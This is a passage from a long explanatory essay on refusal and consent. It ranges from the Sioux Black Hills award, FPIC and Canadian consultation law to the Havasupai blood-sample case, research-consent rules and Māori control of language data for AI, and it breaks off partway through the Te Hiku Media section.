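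### Why the money is still there

Under the 1946 Act, accepting the money would also release the government from all further demands over the same matter, which the tribes do not want. They told PBS (2011) that taking the funds would amount to a sale. When a CNN reporter asked the government in 2025 to disclose the fund's balance, the Oglala Sioux president, Frank Star Comes Out, objected that the request was an underhanded way to make the tribe accept the award implicitly. Nauman (2025) reports in *Black Hills still not for sale* that the tribe also expected disclosure to weaken it in business negotiations and help people who wanted the money shared out.

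Radin's distinction between compensation and redress suggests that the government could pay for breaking the treaty and for a century of lost use while leaving the ownership of the Hills open. The tribes might accept such a payment. Taking the existing award would end their claim, so they cannot accept it as redress without also appearing to accept it as the price of the Hills.

Star Comes Out told Nauman that the tribes would be open to talks about resolving the claim without selling their homelands. Ross Swimmer, who oversaw the fund for the government from 2003 to 2009, told PBS that the federal government still owns much of the land. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the Hills and leave private owners where they were, but Congress never passed it. Like the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed, the tribes reject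 larger sums but might respond to a different kind of offer. Some Lakota are buying land back. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cheyenne River Youth Project, a nonprofit, had bought 40 acres next to Bear Butte, a sacred site, while repeating that the Black Hills were never for sale.

Nobody has published a current balance for the fund. Swimmer said in 2011 that it was worth $1 billion. Giago put the Black Hills award at $757 million in 2022, Nauman reported speculation in 2025 that it exceeded $1 billion, and Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts it above $2 billion. Giago's figure is probably out of date, since it is lower than Swimmer's earlier one and the government may invest the money only where there is no danger of loss. The safest estimate is more than $1 billion.

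Some tribal members want their share of the money, and a group of them sued for it in federal court. Their lawyer, Wanda Howey-Fox, argued that the government would never give the Hills back. The suit did not get them the money. Because the tribes have refused the award, distributing it would probably require an act of Congress.

The members who sued have a serious argument, because many Sioux are very poor and the leaders who refuse on their behalf may not be the ones who most need the money. Still, $1 billion shared among 100,000 people is $10,000 each, and the payment could end a claim that their grandchildren might want to pursue. The treaty suggests a fair way to decide. If three-quarters of all adults, women included, voted to settle, it would be hard to deny that the people had agreed.

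### The Western Shoshone

Congress has already distributed one refused award. The Western Shoshone, who live mainly in Nevada, signed a treaty in 1863 that let settlers cross, mine and build railways on their land but did not cede it. The Indian Claims Commission nevertheless concluded that settlers had ended the Western Shoshone's title by gradual encroachment. In 1977 it awarded them about $26 million for some 24 million acres, little more than a dollar an acre, based on 1872 values. Unlike the Sioux, they received no interest for the century in between.

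Many Western Shoshone wanted the land and refused the money, and in 1979 the government put it in a trust account for them. The ranchers Mary and Carrie Dann, who were sisters, were then fighting a trespass suit for grazing cattle on federal land without a permit, and argued that the land was still Shoshone. In United States v. Dann (1985), the Supreme Court held that the deposit counted as payment, although the Western Shoshone had not accepted it, and that payment barred the sisters from relying on tribal title.

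In 2004 Congress ordered the government to distribute the fund, by then about $145 million, mostly in equal shares to people with at least one-quarter Western Shoshone ancestry. Supporters cited an informal 2002 ballot that had favoured distribution by about ten to one. Opponents, including some tribal governments, disputed the ballot and said that the land had never been for sale. If the ballot was a fair guide, Congress overrode the leaders but did what most of the people wanted. Even so, the distribution is hard to call a free choice, because after the Dann ruling, refusing the money could no longer save the title.

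The ruling suggests that the Sioux, too, do little to preserve their claim in an American court by leaving the money untouched. Their refusal keeps a political claim alive, but Congress could weaken that claim at any time by sending cheques to individuals. Cashing a cheque would not mean agreeing to sell the Hills, but it would make it much easier for outsiders to say that the Sioux had been paid.

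### Whether consent means a veto

The Sioux had a written right of consent, and the United States ignored it. Indigenous peoples have since pressed for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a general standard in international law. Under FPIC, a government or company should seek a people's agreement before it acts, without pressure, and after telling them what they are agreeing to. The 1876 agreement would fail this standard because the government had made food conditional on the Sioux agreeing.

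The best-known statement of the standard is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Canada and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and its articles do not all treat consent the same way.

| Article | What it covers | What the state must do | Is it worded as a veto? |
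|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relocating a people from its land | Not relocate them without their consent and an agreement on fair compensation | Yes |
| 19 | Laws and official measures that may affect a people | Consult in good faith in order to obtain their consent | No |
| 29 | Storing or disposing of hazardous materials on their land | Take effective measures to ensure that it does not happen without their consent | Yes |
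| 32 | Projects affecting their land or resources, such as mines | Consult in good faith in order to obtain their consent before approving the project | No |

The crucial words in articles 19 and 32 are "in order to obtain", which make consent the state's aim without specifying what happens if the state fails to obtain it. The wording was deliberate, as governments would not accept a 1993 draft under which states "shall obtain" consent to such measures. Anyone who reads article 32 as granting a veto therefore has to explain why the negotiators removed the words that would have created one.

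The other side can reply that asking for consent makes no sense if the answer cannot matter. A government that has already decided to approve a mine is only notifying people about it, however many meetings it holds. Good faith does require a government to be open to changing its decision, but that does not establish a veto. An official can be ready to abandon a project if the objections are good and still keep the power to approve it if they are not.

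When land is taken without consent, Article 28 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for redress that can include returning the land or, where that is impossible, fair compensation. For the Black Hills, American courts offered the Sioux only compensation.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a binding judgment, Saramaka People v. Suriname (2007). The Saramaka, whose ancestors escaped from slavery, objected to logging and mining concessions that Suriname had granted on their territory. The court ruled that the state had to consult them, assess the effects beforehand and give them a reasonable share of the benefits. For large projects with a major impact on their territory, the state also had to obtain their consent. This comes close to a veto, but only when the impact is major, so it matters who decides that, since governments and developers have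 an interest in finding the impact minor.

In *Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, treats arguments about a "veto" as a distraction that undermines the standard. It argues that a people may withhold consent, and that this should normally convince the other side not to proceed. A state that goes ahead anyway enters a legal grey area and invites challenges in court. The right to withhold consent is not a veto by the definition used here, because somebody else still decides. But it is much more than a hearing, because the state has to justify going ahead, while the people can refuse without having to justify it.

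### Consultation and title in Canada

Canadian courts have had to turn similar ideas into enforceable rules. In Haida Nation v. British Columbia (2004), the Haida challenged the province's handling of a logging licence on islands they claimed off the Pacific coast. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult whenever it knows of a possible Indigenous right that its decision could harm. The consultation must be deeper when the claim is stronger and the potential harm more serious. But the court said this duty gives a people no veto over what happens to the land before they prove their claim.

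Proving a claim can take decades. The Tsilhqot'in Nation's trial lasted 339 days, and the Supreme Court recognised its title only in 2014. Once title is proven, a government needs the title-holders' consent or must convince a court that a compelling public purpose justifies proceeding without it. Proven title in Canada therefore falls short of a full property rule, but it does let a judge with no stake in the project make the decision instead of officials who want it.

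In 2019 British Columbia passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act to bring its laws into line with the UN Declaration. The Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation relied on it to challenge an online system that let miners register claims on their territories without prior consultation. In 2023 a trial judge found that the province had a duty to consult, but held that the courts could not enforce the Act. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal held that they could enforce it, and that the system conflicted with article 32 of the UN Declaration. MiningWatch Canada's *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026) describes the mining rules as violating a requirement for consent. That overstates the ruling a little, since article 32 requires consultation aimed at consent, and the system provided for no consultation.

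A separate judgment in August 2025 recognised the Cowichan Tribes' title to land near Vancouver, some of it privately owned. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel private owners' titles, but many homeowners were alarmed. David Eby, then premier, tried to change the Act. The Canadian Press' *Elections BC allows petition bid for Indigenous law's repeal to proceed* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he gave up a plan to suspend the Act after many First Nations leaders objected.

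The Conservatives won the election in October 2026 and plan to repeal the Act. The new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to postpone the province's appeal in the Gitxaała case because repeal would make the issues moot, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case* (2026).

The Act also led to an approval in January 2026, when the province allowed the Eskay Creek mine in what *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making* (Follett Hosgood, 2026) reports as its first consent-based decision with a First Nation. Repealing the Act would still leave officials bound by other law, as the Gitxaała member Marion Brown points out in *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC* (2026). She argues that Aboriginal title predates the Act, and that the Supreme Court recognised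 in 1973 that it existed in common law. The duty to consult rests on the constitution, which a province cannot repeal. *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (Chiang, 2026) reports that a court ruled in June 2026 that the province had not properly consulted a First Nation over a large undeveloped gold mine.

### Data centres on Indigenous land

AI developers need land, electricity and water for data centres, and some of their chosen sites are on Indigenous peoples' traditional territories. The largest dispute in Canada concerns Wonder Valley, a $70 billion, 7.5-gigawatt complex that the television investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build in northwest Alberta. Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the nearby Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, told CTV News that he learned of the project from social media at the same time as the public (*First Nation says it wasn't consulted on Wonder Valley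 AI data centre*).

In April 2025 the local municipality obtained a licence to take 6 million cubic metres of water a year from the Smoky River for the project's early stages. Alberta's consultation office had decided that this amount did not trigger the duty to consult. The Nation, which has reserve land near the river, asked a court to review the licence. It also appealed to the province's Environmental Appeals Board, which ruled in April 2026 that the licence did not directly affect the Nation (Zwick, 2026).

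O'Leary's company tried to have the court case thrown out, but in August 2026 a judge refused, holding that the review did not directly affect the company. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026) explains that the company relied on a contract to buy the land and the licence, but had blacked out so much of the contract that the judge could not tell what the company owned. The company has appealed. The law firm advises developers to talk to Indigenous nations early and directly instead of relying on others to secure approvals.

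The Nation has since filed two more challenges, according to *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026). In one, it contests the province's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. In the other, it objects that the province chose the "lowest possible level" of consultation and gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans. The water case was due for a hearing in December 2026.

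Sunshine worries that the complex will worsen drought, heat the surrounding area and harm his people's way of life. The lawsuits rest instead on Treaty 8 of 1899, which protects the Nation's hunting, trapping and fishing across a territory much larger than its reserve. In a 2005 case about a winter road, the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments may take up Treaty 8 land for other purposes, but must first consult the peoples whose treaty rights this would harm. One advantage of basing a refusal on title or treaty is that a court can read the treaty, examine who used the land and check whether officials consulted them, whereas it can seldom test whether people are sincere about what a river means to them.

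It also explains why these refusals should carry more weight than a neighbour's dislike of a project. The Sioux and the Sturgeon Lake Cree governed territory before the present states did, and made agreements with those states as peoples. When they object to what happens on that territory, they are asking others to respect their authority to decide, and a larger payment to each member does not meet that request.

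The argument does not give every nation a veto over everything in its traditional territory. Treaty 8 covers an area larger than France, and dozens of First Nations hold rights there, so individual vetoes could stop almost any development. A scale like the one in Saramaka is more plausible. It would require consent on reserve land and for projects that do major harm, and serious consultation elsewhere. A data centre is also easier to refuse than a mine or a nuclear waste site, because it needs power and cooling but not a particular site, so the developer can usually build somewhere else. When the developer can, a government has a weak claim that it must override a people's refusal.

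Other nations have complained of being left out of such projects. In *Siksika Nation expresses concerns over lack of consultation regarding potential data centre* (Watson, 2026), Chief Sam Crowfoot said that nobody had formally engaged his nation over a data centre in its traditional territory in southern Alberta, despite promises to do so. The right to decide also includes the right to agree. KSL's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* reports that the Wiikwemkoong community in Ontario runs its own data centre and uses it to preserve its heritage. Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute uses the term tribal digital sovereignty for Indigenous nations' authority over data centres, contracts and AI models as well as data. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* adds that, on this view, tribes govern the digital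 world as they do the land, with FPIC for projects that would affect them.

Members can still disagree about what their own institutions support. In the Cree community of Waswanipi in Quebec, a body of the Cree Nation Government gave funding in 2024 to a company planning a small "green edge" data centre. In November 2026 community members campaigned against the project on social media, while its backers said the critics had misunderstood its purpose and scale, according to Quinn (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*. An outside developer seeking the community's consent would have to learn how Waswanipi makes such decisions, because neither a grant nor a social media campaign shows whether the community as a whole agrees.

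## The Havasupai blood samples and refusal in research

A government can often take land from an owner who will not sell, but a medical researcher has to accept a healthy person's refusal to give blood, even if the person gives no reason and the study is important. Research ethics therefore gives people something close to a veto until they agree to take part. Their right to refuse after that is much less clear. The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, learned this after they gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University (ASU).

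### From diabetes to schizophrenia and ancient migration

*Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that 45% of Havasupai men and 50% of women had diabetes, one of the highest rates in the world. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into it. Martin suspected that genes and diet were the causes and brought in an ASU geneticist, Therese Markow.

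The best public record of what followed is the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she applied for a grant to study it almost immediately and got it.

The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Researchers then took blood from more than 200 people by the court's count, or about 400 according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. In return, Arizona State University let 15 members of the tribe take free summer courses.

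The researchers and the donors later disagreed about what the donors had allowed. Martin had repeatedly told the tribal council that diabetes was the only purpose, and the psychiatrist who collected the first samples recalled explaining this to each donor. But the written form described the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. ASU's ethics board had approved research on both conditions. From 1991 another researcher collected samples with only spoken consent.

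Research ethics favours the donors here, because consent covers only what a person understood when she gave it. Diabetes was spreading too fast in the tribe to be genetic, and by November 1991 Markow had reported that its members were too alike genetically for genes to explain who got it. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere nevertheless kept using the samples, for at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers. Some of this work concerned schizophrenia and some inbreeding. Some concerned the migration of ancient peoples from Asia to North America, which even the consent form didn't cover, because migration is not a disorder.

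The migration studies contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. Usborne (2010), in *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, adds that their claim to be the canyon's guardians rests on that belief. Schizophrenia and inbreeding both carry a stigma that could attach to any member of so small a tribe, including people who gave no blood.

Martin learned in 2002 that research on the samples had continued, and he complained to ASU the next year. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended an ASU student's dissertation defence and asked how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission, but she got no clear answer. That May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation.

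### What the settlement gave back

Members of the tribe asked ASU to withdraw them from the research and return their blood. Drabiak-Syed reports that ASU refused, and in 2004 tribe members sued. A trial judge dismissed the case because the claimants had not given enough facts to support the sums they asked for, but the Court of Appeals revived it in 2008. The two sides settled in April 2010, so no court decided whether the donors had consented. Markow maintained that the claims were baseless and would have failed at trial. The settlement also left open how researchers should obtain consent for later, unrelated studies, as Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*.

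The Arizona Board of Regents, which runs the state's universities, paid $700,000 to 41 plaintiffs, or about $17,000 each. The tribe members' lawyers had first offered to settle for $45,000 each. (NIH's teaching slides, *Arizona State University Case*, give the total as $770,000, but the other accounts agree on $700,000.) According to the joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010), the regents also apologised, returned the blood, opened scholarships to members of the tribe and agreed to help seek funding for a clinic and a high school. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* reports that they agreed to return the research data too.

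For the Havasupai, the dead cannot rest if any part of the body, including blood, is missing at burial, so no payment could have taken the place of returning the samples. Tilousi's grandfather and great-grandmother were among the donors who had died while ASU still held their blood. On 22 April 2010 Tilousi collected the vials from the campus at dawn and took them home by van and helicopter. "Their spirits will no longer be locked in a cooler," she told Usborne. After prayers, dancing and singing, the blood was to rest for four days before burial.

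The tribe asked for $50 million and a group of 52 members for $10 million, but these sums don't show that the whole dispute was about price. Arizona law requires anyone who makes a claim against a public body to name a sum for which they would settle, and the members' lawyers said their clients would have preferred to let a jury decide. The tribe described its figure as compensation for past injuries and punishment for ASU. That makes it redress in Radin's sense, and it doesn't show whether members would have sold their permission beforehand.

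The Havasupai objected to particular uses of their blood, not to research itself. They had given it for one purpose without asking for a fee, and Tilousi said that she had nothing against science done properly. People can give something freely for one use and refuse another use at any price. The settlement didn't repair all the harm. The members' lawyers had warned in 2003 that many members now feared going to the clinic, and a donor told the journalist Jana Bommersbach that she no longer went to the one in the village. Avoiding the clinic is a serious harm in a tribe with so much diabetes.

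### Refusing without a reason

Modern rules on consent began with the Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. It made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also let subjects end an experiment, but only if continuing seemed impossible to them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, later widened this into a right to withdraw at any time without reprisal.

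The main US rule for research on people is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 for the research they fund and revised in the 2010s. Researchers must tell people that taking part is voluntary, that they may stop at any time, and that they will not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse or stop. An institutional review board, an ethics committee with at least one member from outside the institution, checks the plans before the work begins.

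Nobody has to justify a refusal, for two practical reasons. If researchers could ask for a justification, they would end up judging it even though they want the person to agree. People would also have to disclose private beliefs to a stranger to be left alone. A Havasupai donor who would not allow schizophrenia research should not need to defend her views on burial to a geneticist.

Property law lets a buyer keep raising the offer for a house until the owner accepts, but research ethics limits what can be offered for consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the principles behind the American rules, warns researchers against offering an excessive or improper reward to obtain consent, which ethicists call undue inducement. They worry that a large payment may lead someone to overlook risks she would otherwise refuse, or to hide an illness that should rule her out of the study.

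It isn't clear how often this happens. In a 2004 study, *Empirical Assessment of Whether Moderate Payments Are Undue or Unjust Inducements*, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked people with high blood pressure whether they would join imaginary drug trials. Higher payments made them more willing to join but no less sensitive to the risks. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that the worry is mostly misplaced, since a review board should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks. Low payments are also a problem, because volunteers may do tiring or unpleasant work for very little.

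The rule helps someone who refuses categorically mainly by discouraging researchers from treating her first answer as the start of a negotiation. It also means that researchers have to justify a higher payment to a review board, whereas in the Black Hills case the government could treat payment as settling the matter.

### Four gaps in the right to refuse

The Common Rule protects research subjects, but it does not count someone as a subject if researchers use only her leftover blood or data without knowing whose it is. As *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains, research on de-identified samples therefore falls outside the rule. Removing names does little to protect a small people. If a paper reports a high risk of schizophrenia among the Havasupai, it affects every Havasupai, however well the researchers have hidden the individual donors. In 2015 federal agencies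 proposed requiring consent for research on nearly all human samples, even those without names. They dropped the proposal after research institutions objected that it would be costly and slow. Consent forms must now say whether researchers may remove people's names and reuse the material without asking again.

Broad consent is a second weak point. Under the revised rule, people can agree to let researchers store their samples and use them in studies that nobody has designed yet. This is convenient for both sides, and many donors are happy with it, but someone who agrees to "medical research" may not imagine a study of where her ancestors came from. The NIH slides recommend considering extra limits for groups that may find certain topics sensitive. If a person refuses broad consent, a review board cannot waive consent to let researchers use her identifiable samples, but the researchers can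 still remove her name and proceed.

Emergencies are another exception. A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash cannot consent to an experimental treatment, and doctors may not have time to find her family. Since 1996 American regulators have allowed some trials to enrol such patients if the existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the researchers have consulted the community and publicised the trial. In the mid-2000s a company tested a blood substitute called PolyHeme in this way, and people could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet. This protected only people who had heard of the trial, got a bracelet and were wearing it when the ambulance came.

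Finally, a participant who withdraws can stop giving blood or answering questions, but researchers may usually keep analysing the data they already have. Regulators insist on this in drug trials, because a dangerous drug could look safe if patients who fared badly removed their results. The argument is much weaker for a study of ancient migration, where the results don't protect other patients.

### Cells that left the body

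Even when patients are known, they may lose control of their tissue once it leaves their bodies. John Moore had leukaemia, and doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles removed his spleen in 1976. For about seven years his doctor, David Golde, had him travel from Seattle to give more blood and other samples. Golde did not tell Moore that he was using his cells to develop a valuable cell line, which the university then patented.

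In Moore v. Regents of the University of California (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests, but it refused to treat the removed cells as Moore's property. The judges feared that doing so would expose scientists who had received cells in good faith to lawsuits over the cells' origin. They also reasoned that the patented cell line was a product of human ingenuity, distinct from the cells taken from Moore. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* describes a similar attitude among scientists who believe that tribal data have no value until researchers have worked on them.

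Justice Stanley Mosk objected in his dissent that the ruling let a patient refuse commercial use but not consent to it in exchange for a share of the profits. Justice Armand Arabian, who agreed with the majority, was troubled by the idea of selling human tissue at all. Someone who would refuse at any price would lose little from the limit Mosk criticized, since she doesn't want a share. But her refusal works only before the operation, and only if the doctor tells her what he plans to do with her tissue.

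Donors in a later case could not choose who held their samples either. About 6,000 men had given tissue or blood to a prostate cancer collection at Washington University in St Louis. When their surgeon, William Catalona, moved to another university, they asked for their samples to go with him. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the samples belonged to Washington University and that the men's right to withdraw did not include a right to move them.

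Henrietta Lacks's family had even less say for most of sixty years. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took tumour cells from Lacks, a Black mother of five with cervical cancer, without asking her. She died that year. The cells, which scientists call HeLa, were the first human cells to keep multiplying indefinitely in a laboratory, and companies later sold them around the world.

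In March 2013 European researchers published the genome of a HeLa cell line, again without asking anyone in the family. Since relatives share DNA, this exposed information about Lacks's living descendants. The researchers took the data down after the family and others objected. That August the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with the family that included no payment. Scientists who want the genome data must apply for them, and two family members sit on the committee that reviews the applications. Papers that use the data acknowledge the family.

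The relatives gained a role in the decisions but no veto, because the committee advises NIH and NIH decides. This seems roughly right for people in their position. The genome describes them only in part, and it matters to a great many patients. A cousin's objection falls somewhere between a first-party and a third-party refusal, and a seat on the committee reflects that better than either no say or complete control.

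The estate later sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific for profiting unjustly from the cells, and in 2023 they settled on confidential terms. It also sued other companies, including Ultragenyx and Novartis. In suits like these, the plaintiff seeks a share of the profits and the cells stay in use, as they would under a liability rule. It is hard to see what else the family could have sought, because HeLa cells are in laboratories all over the world, whereas the Havasupai blood was in freezers that someone could empty.

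### Groups as gatekeepers

The Havasupai complaint was partly about harm to the tribe as a whole, which individual consent forms do not address. Several Native nations have responded by requiring the tribe's permission for research as well as each participant's.

The Navajo Nation had acted before the Havasupai made their discovery. In 2001 a committee of its council told the Nation's research review board to prohibit genetic studies until the Nation had a policy on them, and in 2002 the Nation approved a moratorium, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik’íyáti’* (2024). Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, attribute the moratorium to historical distrust, exploitation, a shortage of expertise and the lack of a policy. The Navajo Nation was therefore refusing only until it could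 set its own terms, which has taken much longer than anyone seems to have expected.

In 2017 the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported near-consensus among leaders, researchers, members and medicine men at a workshop in Albuquerque. Claw and colleagues found less certainty when they surveyed 690 Navajo people in 2018 and 2019. Of those surveyed, 63% hadn't known about the moratorium on genetic research and 46% were unsure whether to lift it. Most wanted safeguards first, such as a policy that protected their data. The researchers recruited people mainly at public meetings and on doorsteps, so the percentages are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that a whole people shares the views expressed at a workshop.

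A bill introduced in November 2024 proposed a policy under which the Navajo Nation would own whatever came out of genetic research on its people, plants and animals, and decide when to share the data. The Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda Regular Meeting* (2026) shows that a working group was still reviewing the policy in May 2026. The delay has held up some research. A researcher who studies how genes affect people's responses to medicines told Arizona Public Radio (2021) that she could do this work with other tribes but not with the Navajo Nation.

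Tribal review boards are more flexible than a moratorium because they examine each study and can approve it, change it or turn it down. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* describes this authority as covering every part of a project, including the publication of results and the use of de-identified and aggregate data. The boards' authority therefore extends to the studies that the Common Rule leaves out. A policy that the Arizona Board of Regents adopted in 2018 requires the state's universities to consult tribes about research that concerns them.

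A group that controls research on its members can also approve it. *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* describes a study that members of the Picuris Pueblo in New Mexico themselves chose to pursue. They wanted to learn about their population's history from DNA, the kind of research the Havasupai had objected to. Two years of consultation with a Danish laboratory led to a signed agreement. The tribal council then gave permission, and each participant gave individual consent.

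The bioethicist Eric Juengst opposed group permission in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). He argued that geneticists study breeding populations, whose boundaries nobody knows until the research is under way. Such a population has no moral standing of its own and no leaders who could give permission, so researchers ask a tribe or an ethnic group to stand in for it. This ties the findings to a named community and exposes it to stigma. The community's permission cannot protect it, because scientists can learn much the same things from related people elsewhere. Juengst thought it better for scientists to warn individuals about the risks to their groups and let each person decide.

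This is a good argument against asking "the Irish" or "Ashkenazi Jews" for permission, since nobody could give it. It is less persuasive about the Havasupai, because a tribe's authority comes from being a government, with a council, members and territory, and not from shared genes. A tribe can decide who does research there for the same reason it can decide who mines there. That is also why the standard of free, prior and informed consent applies to it. Much of the harm to the Havasupai came from papers that named them, and a council that had to approve publication could have prevented it.

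Juengst is still right that a group's refusal has limited reach. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants acknowledged scientists can draw genetic conclusions about one people from its relatives across a border. They responded by calling for wider solidarity among Indigenous peoples, which would help only if the others also refused.

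The 36 participants in the three-day workshop, held in 2021, discussed an even larger gap. About 71% of tribal citizens in the United States live off tribal land, where a tribal board has no clear authority over research. Many live there because of past federal policies that moved people to cities. A national health study such as NIH's *All of Us* can recruit them without asking any tribe. Participants argued that individual rights should not override harm to the group, and that tribes have a duty to protect their citizens wherever they live. One proposed that councils take an official position on a study and send it to their urban members, who would then decide for themselves.

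That proposal seems the best answer for members who want to take part. Suppose a Navajo woman in Phoenix has a disease that runs in her family and wants to join a study of it. If her tribe could forbid this because her genes also reveal something about others, it would be controlling what she does with her own body. Everyone's genes reveal something about other people. A man's genome reveals a good deal about his sister, yet she has no veto over his taking part in research.

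The case is different if the researchers want her because she is Navajo and plan to publish findings about the Navajo people. They are then studying the tribe, and she can consent only for herself. Researchers could leave out the tribe's name and accept individual consent, or use the name and seek the tribe's permission too. Leaving out the name would do little harm to a study of one family's disease, but it would make a study of Havasupai origins pointless, which suggests that the tribe should have had the final say over that study.

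### What carries over to AI training

AI developers also reuse material that people gave for some other purpose, but few of them work under research rules. The Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded work, and it exempts research that reuses publicly available information. A company that collects public web pages to train a model usually doesn't need a review board's approval or ask anyone's permission.

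*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), by Pistilli and Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face, explains why consent would be difficult even for a willing developer. One obstacle, the scope problem, is that a person can agree to the first use of her data but cannot foresee everything a general-purpose system might produce from it. Another, the temporality problem, is that she cannot really withdraw, because removing her data's influence from a trained model is difficult and may be impossible at scale.

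Both problems arose in Supai. The consent form's broad wording left room for studies the donors had not imagined, and no settlement could make readers forget the published papers. The AI case differs mostly in degree. ASU had a few hundred vials and knew whose they were, while a developer may have text from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the company.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes three stages, in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have real influence over the result. On this account, most people whose data train AI systems have not been informed. The paper draws on interviews with 12 people, including data workers, activists and developers, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

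A developer could reply that asking everyone is impracticable, and research ethics partly supports this. A review board may waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and does not harm people's rights or welfare. Using one forum post among billions of documents probably poses less risk to its author than using a blood sample poses to its donor, and the Nuremberg Code would be a weak basis for a right to be asked about every such post.

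Under the research rules, someone other than the researcher decides whether to waive consent, while AI companies generally make that judgement for themselves. A review board can sometimes waive consent for identifiable material because asking people is impracticable, but not for anyone who has already refused broad consent. That principle transfers easily to AI. A developer may be unable to ask a hundred million people, but this is no reason to ignore the thousand who have already refused, especially when it can train the model without their material.

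The case for full research standards is strongest when the data resemble what the Havasupai gave. Medical records, genetic data, and recordings from a small, identifiable people can reveal things about those who provided them, and removing names may not prevent this. AI systems are trained on the kind of pooled, nameless data that the Common Rule leaves unprotected, so a tribal board's authority over aggregate data is a better model for such material than an individual consent form.

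Anyone who later receives the data also has to know about a refusal. Havasupai blood passed from one laboratory to another without the limits that Martin had promised the council. Participants in the 2021 workshop recommended labelling data with their origin and the uses that the people concerned have allowed. Developers would need to check such labels before training, while they can still leave the material out.

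## Te Hiku Media and Indigenous control of language data

The Havasupai could take their blood home because one university still had it in freezers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to avoid having to ask for anything back by keeping its recordings of the Māori language, te reo Māori, on its own systems. It has refused to sell the recordings to companies and has used them to build its own AI tools.

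Te Hiku Media has broadcast from the town of Kaitaia since December 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or tribes. It gives its own account in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), whose title describes a living language passed between generations. The station exists because that language, te reo Māori, nearly died out. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that an 1867 law made English the only language for teaching Māori children, and that schools shamed and beat pupils who spoke te reo. After Māori moved to the cities in the following decades, the share who spoke it fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987, and the government began funding tribal radio three years later.

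### Ten days of recording

Over two decades the station built an archive of fluent speakers, including the grandmother of chief executive Peter-Lucas Jones, a woman born in the late nineteenth century. Jones wanted to put the archive online because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North and cannot pick up the local form of the language from neighbours. The tribes agreed, but neither Jones nor Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer, wanted to upload the recordings to YouTube or Facebook. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* notes that Google's terms let it make derivative works from uploads, which may include training AI. In 2014 Te Hiku launched its own platform instead.

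Two years later, Jones began interviewing speakers in their nineties and wanted a transcript of each interview. Few people knew te reo well enough to write one, and the work was slow. Speech recognition software could do it, but developers train it on audio that somebody has already transcribed, so Te Hiku would have needed the same few experts to produce the training data.

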